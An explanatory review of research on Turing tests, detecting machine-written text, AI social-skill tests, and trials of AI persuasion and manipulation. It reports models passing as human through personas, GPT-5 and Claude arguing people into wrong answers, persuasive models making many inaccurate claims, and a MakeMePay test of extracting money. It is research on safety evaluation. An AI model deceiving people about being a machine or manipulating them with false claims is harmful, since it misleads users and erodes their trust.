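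With this standard method, the software was right at least 85% of the time for every model. Giving models examples of a user's writing and choosing the best of 20 candidate replies lowered the software's accuracy, but only to about 70–80%. Selecting replies that were harder to detect also meant that they were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written.

Emotional tone was one of the most persistent differences between models and people. A reply's toxicity score ranked among the most useful features for distinguishing nearly every model from people on all three platforms. The researchers also counted words related to 194 topics and feelings, and found that models and people differed in how much they used words for positive emotion, affection and optimism.

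A model could be harder to detect and still get the emotions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus were among the models the software was worst at distinguishing from people, yet they differed from people on some of the largest numbers of topics and feelings. Pagan and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than versions without that training. This fits, but doesn't prove, Jones and Bergen's 2023 suggestion that training models to avoid controversy might make their replies generic.

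The experiment provides less evidence about the models that pass Turing tests. Eight of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. They wrote single replies without seeing the full conversation, which people had seen. The one-sentence limit could also have made some replies easier to detect, since length was one of the cues. The results show that emotional tone contains information about who wrote a text, but not that human judges notice it.

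### Cues that judges miss

*Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026) compares the cues in a text with those that judges use. The texts were answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each judge read one story and two correct answers, one from a person and one from a model, then had to identify either the human's or the AI's answer and explain their choice. 1,904 people judged answers from GPT-4 and 1,920 judged answers from GPT-5.

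The researchers measured 12 features of each answer, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and references to emotion. Using only these features, a simple statistical model could identify the human answer 98% of the time against GPT-4 and 93% of the time against GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's, with fewer typos. GPT-5's were about as long as people's but had more punctuation and fewer typos. References to emotion were not among the main differences, perhaps because the answers explained a story rather than expressing the writer's own feelings.

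Judges did much worse than the statistical model. Their d′ fell from 1.36 against GPT-4 to 0.77 against GPT-5 when they had to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human's. It fell partly because GPT-5 wrote more like a person, and partly because judges used the available cues less well.

To measure this, the researchers fitted one set of weights, e, to show how strongly each feature indicated the true author. They fitted another set, r, to show how strongly it predicted the judges' choices. They then calculated how well the two matched:

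alignment = Σeᵢrᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

The result is 1 if judges give every feature the right relative weight, about 0 if their weights are unrelated to the right ones, and −1 if their weights are the exact opposite. Against GPT-4, it was 0.78 when judges looked for the AI and 0.70 when they looked for the human. Against GPT-5, the corresponding figures were 0.62 and 0.35. Judges still tended to treat length as a clue even though it no longer distinguished the human from the AI, and they made little use of punctuation and typos.

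Judges did better when asked to find the AI answer than when asked to find the human one, even though each pair contained one of each and the two tasks were therefore logically the same. If this also holds in live chats, three-party tests that ask judges to pick the human may slightly underestimate how well people can detect machines.

The reasons judges gave only partly matched the features that predicted their choices. For GPT-4's answers, the alignment score between the two was about 0.63. When judges tried to pick out GPT-5's answers, the match was no better than chance. The percentages Jones and Bergen report for judges' reasons may therefore partly reflect what judges think should matter.

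GPT-5 was a much better judge than people were, with a d′ of about 2, but it explained its choices less accurately. For example, it cited detail as a sign of AI authorship, but it was more likely to judge detailed writing as human. This matters for methods like *HAL*, which relied on GPT-5's explanations, although *HAL* also checked the resulting statements against the witnesses' true identities.

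The exact cues in *Beyond pass or fail* may not apply to a Turing test, because the models weren't trying to pass as human and judges couldn't question them. But judges in a Turing test probably also rely on outdated cues. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answers, and they relied on punctuation and typos instead of length. Jones and Bergen found no such advantage for frequent users in live chats, where a persona prompt can change the habits those users have learned to recognise.

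## Does passing show that a model has social skill?

A model that passes a Turing test has succeeded at seeming human, but we can't tell from the verdict whether it read the judge and adapted or just had a style that suits most judges.

### The case for

Judges mostly ask about things that social skill should help with, such as daily life, feelings and opinions, and seldom test knowledge or reasoning.

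Jones and Bergen also value the test because it is live and adversarial. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so a model may do well because it has memorised similar questions. A judge in a Turing test can ask anything and keep following up on a weak answer.

The model also has to stay in character. In the 15-minute games, it had to keep its character's life story consistent over about 22 messages, hide most of its knowledge, and respond to teasing or accusations as its character would. ELIZA could not do this, and judges rarely chose it as the human.

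Passing is good evidence that a model can hold a conversation competently, but weaker evidence that it can read the other person and adapt to them. Judges in the five-minute games sent each witness only a few messages, often small talk, and a bored teenager's short reply suits almost any of them. Jones and Bergen did not test whether the winning models treated different judges differently.

### How a model can seem more human than people

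Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over real people in almost three quarters of games. Jones and Bergen explain this by distinguishing being humanlike from matching a judge's idea of what humans are like. A witness can also win by not fitting the judge's idea of a machine, which is how ELIZA's rudeness won it some votes.

Real people vary in how well they match judges' expectations of a human. If two people competed as witnesses, the one with the more typical manner would probably win more often. A model therefore only has to match those expectations better than most people do. In the bell-curve model, a 73% win rate means that GPT-4.5's average impression was about 0.86 standard deviations above the average human's, which is higher than about 80% of real people's impressions.

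Jones and Bergen compare a model that judges pick as the human over a real person to a model that writes better poetry or code than most people. The comparison is only partly right, because someone who prefers a model's poem may be correct that it is better, but a judge who picks the model as the human is always wrong.

Jones and Bergen suggest that human witnesses with the same persona might have matched GPT-4.5, which would be easy to test. If people with the persona won about half of their games against GPT-4.5, its advantage would have come from the role. If they still lost most games, GPT-4.5 would be better at playing the role than they were.

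If verdicts depend on judges' expectations, they should change as those expectations change. Judges who learn that prompted models write in terse lowercase may start to count that style as evidence that a witness is a machine. Segersven and Henttonen describe a similar change in how useful language is as a clue. In earlier sociological studies where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to, language was the most accurate clue because impostors got the group's style wrong. In the Finnish test, judges who relied on language failed to identify the model. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the Turing test as an experiment in cultural competence in a particular setting, with a result that also depends on how much the judges know about AI.

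Matching other people's expectations can be a social skill, as in a job interview. But in the three-party experiments, the researchers did much of the matching when they chose the persona, and GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without that persona. In the Finnish test, a model generated the role prompt, so people don't always have to write it. Still, any prompt written before the conversation can only reflect what judges are like in general, not the particular judge.

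### Can style alone produce a pass?

Jones and Bergen argue that models "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone", because a model that passes must seem more human than half of the people it competes against.

Suppose that judges always pick the more informal writer. The model is always informal, 40% of human witnesses are informal, and judges choose at random when both witnesses are. The model beats every formal human and half of the informal ones, so its win rate is:

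0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 80%

The model seems more human than most people here, as Jones and Bergen require, but only because of one cue, its informality. If a share h of human witnesses is informal, the model's win rate is 1 − h/2. Even if every human were informal, it would win 50% of the time and pass.

Real judges don't all follow one rule. Suppose instead that a share c of them do, while the rest choose as judges did when GPT-4.5 had no persona, giving it a 36% win rate. With 40% of humans informal, the overall win rate is:

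0.8c + 0.36(1 − c)

In this example, the model's pass rate reaches 50% when about a third of judges follow the rule, and matches GPT-4.5's actual 73% when about 84% do. Judges cited style in 27% of their reasons, so style alone could plausibly lift a model to a narrow pass, though these reasons are only a rough guide to the cues judges used. Style would have to decide most games to explain GPT-4.5's result, unless the persona also helped in other ways. The exact shares depend on the 40% figure, which is invented.

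Jones and Bergen's argument is right in a more limited way. An informal style helps only if nothing else gives the model away, and a model that replied in lowercase but ignored the question would probably still fail. So a model needs to be competent at conversation to pass, but style can determine whether a competent model passes.

The style doesn't have to come from understanding the judge. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) attributes models' convincing imitations to very precise instructions, such as which slang or misspellings to use, rather than to the models working out a message's purpose and choosing a style to suit it.

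### An experiment to separate style from skill

*Beyond pass or fail* came closest to separating understanding from style. It used only correct answers, so judges could not identify the machine by its misunderstandings, but they could still identify it by its style.

A live test could control for style by passing all messages from human and machine witnesses through the same filter, which would make the text lowercase, correct spelling, remove punctuation and limit length. The filter should follow fixed rules, because a language model rewriting the messages might make the human witnesses sound like machines. If GPT-4.5's advantage disappeared with the filter on, these surface features would explain most of it. Slang and other word choices would need a separate control, such as giving the human witnesses the same persona as the model.

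The researchers could also test whether the model adapts to the judge by varying how much of the conversation it is given. One version would get the whole conversation, and another only the judge's latest message and a fixed life story. If both were judged human equally often, passing would require little attention to the particular judge.

Researchers would also need to check that the witnesses' styles matched. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has a scoring guide they could adapt for this. It rates wording, tone, length and spelling separately from what a reply does, such as asking a question or giving an opinion.

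### Tests of emotional understanding

Researchers have also measured parts of social skill without asking anyone to identify a machine. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests designed for people in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must decide whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In others, the test-taker must decide how best to handle a difficult situation, such as a colleague who starts crying ten minutes before a meeting.

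Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. For a separate comparison, Schlegel and colleagues also gave the tests to new groups of 90 to 97 people on Prolific, whose scores are included in the table.

| Test | Six models | Original human sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing another person's emotions (STEM) | 78% | 52% | 69% (short version) |
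| Understanding emotions (STEU) | 78% | 60% | 63% (short version) |
| Recognising mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | 85% | 67% | 68% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing colleagues' and clients' emotions (GECo) | 75% | 45% | 54% |
| Average | 81% | 56% | 62% |

The models lead the newer samples by about 19 points instead of 25. This is only a rough correction because two of the tests were short versions, but the lead is still large.

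Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the models' lead over the original sample. The full questions for the first three tests are available online, but those for the workplace test of regulating one's own emotions are protected by copyright. The models still led by 30 points on that test, as much as on any of the others.

ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests of this kind. People scored about the same overall on its versions (63%) as on the originals (62%), and most of its scenarios were not close copies of existing ones.

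These results show that the models know a lot about emotions and what usually helps. But the questions describe the situation and list the possible answers, so the models did not have to get any information from a real person or adjust their approach when a reply went badly.

### Tests of reasoning about other people's minds

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests more of what social skill requires. Theory of mind means understanding people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs, desires and other mental states. In the paper's game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target player to choose one of three proposals.

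For example, the proposals might differ in their effects on the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Suppose the persuader wants A and the target initially prefers C. The target will switch to A if it learns two particular facts, but it will choose B if it learns all four. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold the other two.

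In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other the persuader had to ask. The target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it, so the persuader could succeed only by revealing the right facts. Revealing six facts at random would work about 7.5% of the time.

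*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and compared the model with the 124 people from the earlier study.

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values visible | Target's knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

o3 was much better than people at choosing which facts to reveal when the information was visible, but it did no better than chance when the information was hidden. It tended to reveal facts when it should have been finding out what the target thought. It asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, and revealed 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5.

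Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 can match arguments to preferences it has been given, but may not understand how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including poor planning over several steps and trouble with an unusually unhelpful partner. People weren't very good at the game either, succeeding less than a third of the time.

In later experiments with human targets, o3 was at least as persuasive as human persuaders, even though it asked very few questions. One likely reason is that people, unlike the program, volunteer information. A model can therefore achieve its goal in a conversation without the careful questioning that the hidden version requires, and it might pass a Turing test in the same way.

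In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) found better results for a newer model in a different kind of task, where it had to make characters believe particular things by moving people and objects between rooms. To give a character a false belief about where a clock is, for instance, the model could let him see the clock in one room, send him away and then move it. Harder tasks involved one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

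GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 people who had first passed two simple practice tasks. On the tasks that required a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, and the human success rate was between Claude's and GPT-5's.

Slater and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was less consistent than people across the five settings, which included a hospital and a hotel. The evidence for this is limited because GPT-5's success rate had a standard deviation of about five percentage points across settings, and with only 120 tasks per setting, chance could account for nearly four of those points.

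This result is consistent with o3's failure. The characters always did as they were told, and the model could work out their beliefs from what it had let them see, so it never had to discover a stranger's beliefs by talking to them. GPT-5 might also be better than o3 at doing that, but this experiment didn't test it.

### Tests of reaching social goals

SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for testing social intelligence, comes closest to covering all parts of social skill. Two characters each receive a private goal, such as persuading the other to donate to a charity, and interact for up to 20 turns. A grader, usually a language model, then rates them on seven scales, including whether they reached their goals and how believable they were.

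The environment has 450 tasks, 70 of them especially hard, according to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026). In that paper's main experiments, GPT-4o always played the other character. A high score there shows that a model succeeded with another model, which may be easier or harder to deal with than a person. Extensions of the environment include *SocialVeil* (2026), which adds barriers to communication.

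Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, ran the same pairs of characters through 40 consecutive episodes and had GPT-4 rate believability and goal completion separately, each from 0 to 10. GPT-4's believability scores had been too high, so Goel and Zhu added a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or ignoring a question. Each fault lowered the believability score by five points, so two faults reduced it to zero.

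When the models received full transcripts of earlier episodes, their believability and goal scores both declined over time. When they received short summaries instead, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored almost perfectly on both scales. Goel and Zhu then added five scenarios that required the characters to use what they had learned about each other. The models remained just as believable, but their goal scores dropped sharply. People who played the same scenarios did well on both scales throughout.

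A model can therefore stay believable while failing to achieve its character's goals. The evidence covers only five scenarios and models from 2024, and the summaries may have left out details that the models needed. If so, the drop would reflect a weakness in the memory system more than in social skill. GPT-4 also rated believability by whether the behaviour was natural and fitted the character, not by whether it could fool a suspicious person.

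### Models that have taken both kinds of test

Some models have results from both Turing tests and direct tests.

| Model | Turing test result | Direct test result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Judged human in 54% of two-party games with a persona | Full marks on 119 of 120 answers about story characters |
| GPT-4o | Judged human in 77% of two-party games with a persona; won 22% of three-party games without one | Near-perfect scores in ordinary SOTOPIA episodes with summaries; worse than people in the hidden version of MindGames |
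| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Won 56% of five-minute three-party games with a persona | Worse than people in the hidden version of MindGames |
| GPT-5 | Won 59% of 15-minute three-party games with a persona | Full marks on 120 of 120 answers about story characters; better than people at planning others' beliefs |

GPT-4 did well on a direct test of social skill, a set of questions about stories on which people earned full marks for only 295 of 400 answers. Judges could still often tell GPT-4's full-mark answers from people's. Similarly, the voice systems that Li and colleagues tested were recognizable by their delivery.

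LLaMa, by contrast, passed the three-party test with a persona but was one of five models that struggled in the first MindGames study when the target's knowledge and values were hidden. The models asked about everything the target knew and valued in at most 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%.

The difference between GPT-4o's two Turing test results is a reason not to treat either as a measure of its social skill. The tests used different formats and judges, but the persona probably explains much of the difference, as it did for GPT-4.5. A persona might bring out abilities that a model doesn't otherwise use, or it might only change how the model writes.

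These comparisons combine experiments that used different prompts, and four models are too few to show whether passing and social skill usually go together. Researchers could find out by giving a few dozen models the same persona, testing them in both a three-party Turing test and the hidden version of MindGames, and checking whether the models that win the Turing test more often also ask better questions in MindGames.

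## Can a system influence people who know it is a machine?

A system can change what people believe and do without passing as human. In one experiment, nearly everyone who received advice from GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, and most of them still switched from their own answer to the one it recommended.

### How an influence test works

Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which talks to the system about the topic being studied, or to a control group, which does not. The control group often chats with an AI about something neutral, so that both groups spend time talking to a machine. Everyone then answers the same question or faces the same choice, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages.

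Suppose that 2,000 people, split evenly into a treatment group and a control group, rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and both groups start with an average of 50. Afterwards the treatment group averages 61 and the control group 52. The control group rose by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because answering the question twice made people think about it, so the estimated effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9, so the true effect is probably between 7 and 11 points.

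The average does not show how many people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved 9 points, or one person in five might have moved 45 points and the rest not at all.

Studies can measure influence by a stated attitude, as in this example, or by a choice with real consequences, such as giving away money or signing a petition. These choices are stronger evidence, since changing a rating is easy and people may do it because they have guessed what the researchers want.

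Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both kinds of outcome in 14,779 UK adults. Language models spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign a real petition on topics such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Participants had to enter their name and email address to sign. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

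The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine several strategies). Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, but with so few combinations the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

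Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. An experiment that measures only attitudes could therefore miss a system's ability to get supporters to act.

### Advice from an AI that people recognised

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded influence and identification in the same experiment. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor" and answered them again. The advisor had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

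In the last of the paper's four experiments, either GPT-5 or another participant advised people, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. People ended up with the advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% when it was another participant.

Those figures include questions on which the participant already agreed with the advisor. The final question is a better test because the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer on that question. About 71% of the people GPT-5 advised switched to its answer, compared with about 49% of those with a human advisor (both calculated from the figures for separate groups).

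The experiment had no comparison group without advice. In their earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated how many people would switch by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is a person's confidence in their first answer. People were on average 90% confident before the final conversation, so by this formula only about 5% would have switched without being persuaded.

At the end, participants said whether their advisor was a human or an AI. Of the 140 people whom GPT-5 had advised, 94% said it was an AI, and 69% of those who said so had switched to its answer on the final question. Eight of the nine people who thought it was human had switched (89%). The difference is not significant (p = 0.243), and with only nine people the true rate could be from about 57% to 98%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether seeming human would have made GPT-5 more persuasive, but it didn't need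 to seem human to persuade most people.

Some participants may have recognised GPT-5 as a machine only when the final survey asked them about it. However, they had a strong clue from the start, because GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as those of human advisors but arrived at similar intervals.

Participants were much less sure about human advisors, and 53% of those who had one thought it was an AI. This belief made little difference to how often they switched, with rates of 51% and 47% in the two groups. The comparison includes 123 people, so a very large effect is unlikely, but an effect of 10 or 15 points is still possible.

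In two-party Turing test terms, GPT-5 had a pass rate of 6% against a human baseline of 47% (a d′ of about 1.45). The same model won 59% of its 15-minute three-party games when it had a persona. As an advisor, it was easy to identify but still more persuasive than people.

Learning that earlier advice had been wrong gave people more protection. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 tried to talk students out of correct answers they were, on average, 95% confident in. Among students who had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, it succeeded 67% of the time if its previous advice had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among students without this feedback, the corresponding rates were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference.

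Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so they lost no money by giving in. People with money at stake might have resisted more.

### A trusted advisor that did not change donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and a control group received no advice. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including the human advisors.

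The researchers truthfully told all participants whether their advisor was an AI or a human. Everyone in the AI group believed this, so their 100% recognition rate doesn't measure their ability to detect a machine. In the human group, however, only 64% believed they had talked to a person.

Participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure. Yet the average donation was £25.80 with advice from the AI, £28.30 with advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences in donations is statistically significant. The data are compatible with the AI's advice having reduced the average donation by as much as £10 or increased it by as much as £1.

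ChatGPT-5.5 received a description of the decision and an instruction to stay on topic, but no goal, so this null result doesn't show that people can resist influence from a known machine. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. It also affirmed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. People may rate an advisor as convincing because it agrees with them, so a high rating may be weak evidence of influence.

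The comparison with the control group has another weakness. People in the two advice groups stated a provisional donation before the conversation, while the control group decided only once. Stating an amount first may have made people reluctant to change it.

### What drives persuasion in the largest trials?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. Among people who had disagreed with the model's position, the effect was 15.2 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

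The consent form included a warning that participants might talk to an AI model, so the effect didn't depend on keeping that possibility secret. But the warning doesn't establish what each person believed during the chat.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 points |
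| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to be persuasive | +2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training (estimate) | +1.6 points |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | +0.4 points |

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the most persuasive conversations, models made an average of 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall. But a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

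These findings are almost the reverse of what works in a Turing test. A persuasive model writes at length and seems to know a great deal, whereas the persona that helped GPT-4.5 pass wrote replies of a few words and claimed to know little. Models were also less persuasive when prompted to draw out participants' views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

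### Models against people who are paid to persuade

A model can influence people and still be less persuasive than a human. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz for 1,242 people. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders promoted. The promoted answer was correct on some questions and wrong on others. The instructions said the partner could be "another human participant or an AI".

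Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a person did. These rates alone don't measure influence, because people would sometimes have chosen the same answer anyway. A control group who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

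Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question of the quiz and fell by about one point with each further question. Quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had rejected a false argument and stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. As in the advice study, people seem to have become warier of a model once they had evidence that it was unreliable.

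The advantage also depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did not achieve a significantly higher overall compliance rate than the human persuaders had in the first.

Most quiz participants had no special skill in persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited more skilled persuaders: debaters (including four world champions), canvassers who raise money for a living, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people. Some of the debaters later returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

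The table gives each group's effect on political attitudes, compared with a neutral chat, and how much larger the models' effect was.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
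| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Five to ten months later, the models still had a larger effect than the human persuaders, but nearly all of the persuasion had faded. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

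Three differences between the studies may explain why this result doesn't match the unchanged donations in the £97 lottery. Claude, unlike ChatGPT-5.5, had instructions to ask for money. The sums were also very different, and £1 is easy to give away. Finally, the lottery participants knew what they were talking to, while Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human. Nobody has varied these three things separately, so the two studies can't show how much that knowledge mattered.

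### Does a more humanlike style help?

The researchers in the expert trials did not ask participants whether their partner was human, because most people had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Many probably guessed when they were talking to a machine, because the models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

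In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at human speed and length, with a delay of about 92 seconds and an average of 55 words. Participants rated these models 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale. But the models' effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, which left them no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

The limits also reduced the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which could explain the whole loss, so the result doesn't show that seeming human makes a system less persuasive. To isolate the effect of seeming human, researchers have to keep the messages the same and change only what people are told about their source.

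The condition shows that a designer may have to choose between making a model pass for a person and making it persuasive. Short, slow messages help it pass, but they leave less room for the arguments that change people's minds.

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Claude succeeded because it sounded more certain than people did. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which partly accounted for its advantage in the quiz. In the expert trials, however, the models used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where people want to know which of two answers is right, than in a political argument.

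### Testing for manipulation

Tests for manipulation also measure what people do, and don't require them to mistake the system for a person. OpenAI introduced one called MakeMePay, in which a model tries to get money from its conversation partner by any means, without offering a specific cause.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lesson about AI could protect people from its influence. The 274 participants either watched a video on the history of AI or played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. Each then talked to one of three GPT-4o agents. One played MakeMePay, one asked for a charity donation and one recommended hotels while favouring certain options. The researchers recorded whether each person agreed to pay or chose a favoured hotel.

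People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the video group. The drop in the share of people persuaded is smaller. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, the share in the game group would be about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

The game included examples of manipulation and of how models use emotional appeals, so it taught people more than the fact that their partner was a machine. The game may have worked by making them look for a motive. Participants who had played it gave more to charity than the video group did, but less to the MakeMePay agent. Both comparisons include only people who gave something.

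Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute helped to carry out three of the studies: the petition experiments, the trial with 76,977 people and the comparison with expert persuaders. The main outcomes were attitudes, signatures and donations, and none of the studies measured influence by whether people judged the system to be human or a machine. A safety check based on such judgements would not have flagged GPT-5 in the advice study, where 94% of people recognised it as a machine and most of them took its advice.

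## Does being taken for a human give a system more influence?

People often follow advice from a system they know is a machine, but they might follow it more readily if they took it for a person.

### Why people's guesses can't settle the question

People who talk to a hidden model guess whether it is human during the conversation, from the same messages that may or may not persuade them. So researchers can't isolate the effect of being taken for a human by asking people afterwards what they thought the model was and comparing its influence on those who say "human" and those who say "machine".

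Suppose a model argues well in 100 conversations and badly in another 100. The good arguments persuade 60% of people, and 80% guess "machine" because the arguments seem too polished for a human. The bad arguments persuade 20%, and 40% guess "machine". The guess doesn't affect anyone's opinion. Even so, 56 of the 120 people who guess "machine" change their minds (47%), compared with 24 of the 80 who guess "human" (30%). If the persuasive messages had been warm and chatty instead, people who guessed "human" could have been the ones who changed their minds more often.

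In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question with GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. The researchers did not say who the opponent was and told participants that spotting an AI was not the goal. Afterwards, about three quarters of those who had debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, while only 52% of those who had debated a person identified their opponent correctly. People who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view than people who thought it was a human, with a plausible range of 3% to 83%.

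Salvi and colleagues found that people agreed more with an opponent they took for an AI. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, in which case passing would make a model less persuasive. But they also point out that the guess might not have caused the difference, since people may have suspected an AI because the arguments were so good.

Statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4 did best when it knew its opponent's age, politics and other personal details, with 81% higher odds of gaining agreement than a human debater. Adjusting for participants' guesses reduced this to 70%. But the guess is partly a product of the debate, so the adjustment can remove part of a real effect or introduce a false one. (In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, the researchers withdrew a claim that the personal details themselves had made GPT-4 significantly more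 persuasive.)

### Crossing the true source with the source label

A better experiment separately randomises who writes the messages (the true source) and what participants hear about the writer (the source label). This gives four groups. The table shows made-up results, in points of opinion change.

| Who wrote the messages | Label: "a person" | Label: "an AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
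| A model | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | |

The true source has an effect of 8.5 − 5.5 = 3 points, so the model writes more persuasive messages than the person. The label has an effect of 8 − 6 = 2 points, so people are more open to messages they think a person wrote.

In this example, the human label makes the person's messages 1 point more persuasive and the model's 3 points more persuasive, so the model gains 3 points by passing as human. The difference between the two gains is called an interaction, and estimating it takes a larger sample than estimating the average effect of either the label or the writer. Even when labelled as a machine, the model persuades people slightly more (7 points) than the person labelled as human does (6 points).

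Many researchers use only messages written by a model and vary whether they are labelled as human or AI. This lets them measure how much being taken for a human adds to the messages' influence, but not compare the model's writing with a person's.

The method has two weaknesses. A label can work only if people believe it, so researchers need to check that they do. A label may also convey more than "human" or "AI". People may respond to the expertise implied by "a policy expert", for example.

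### Policy arguments and false beliefs

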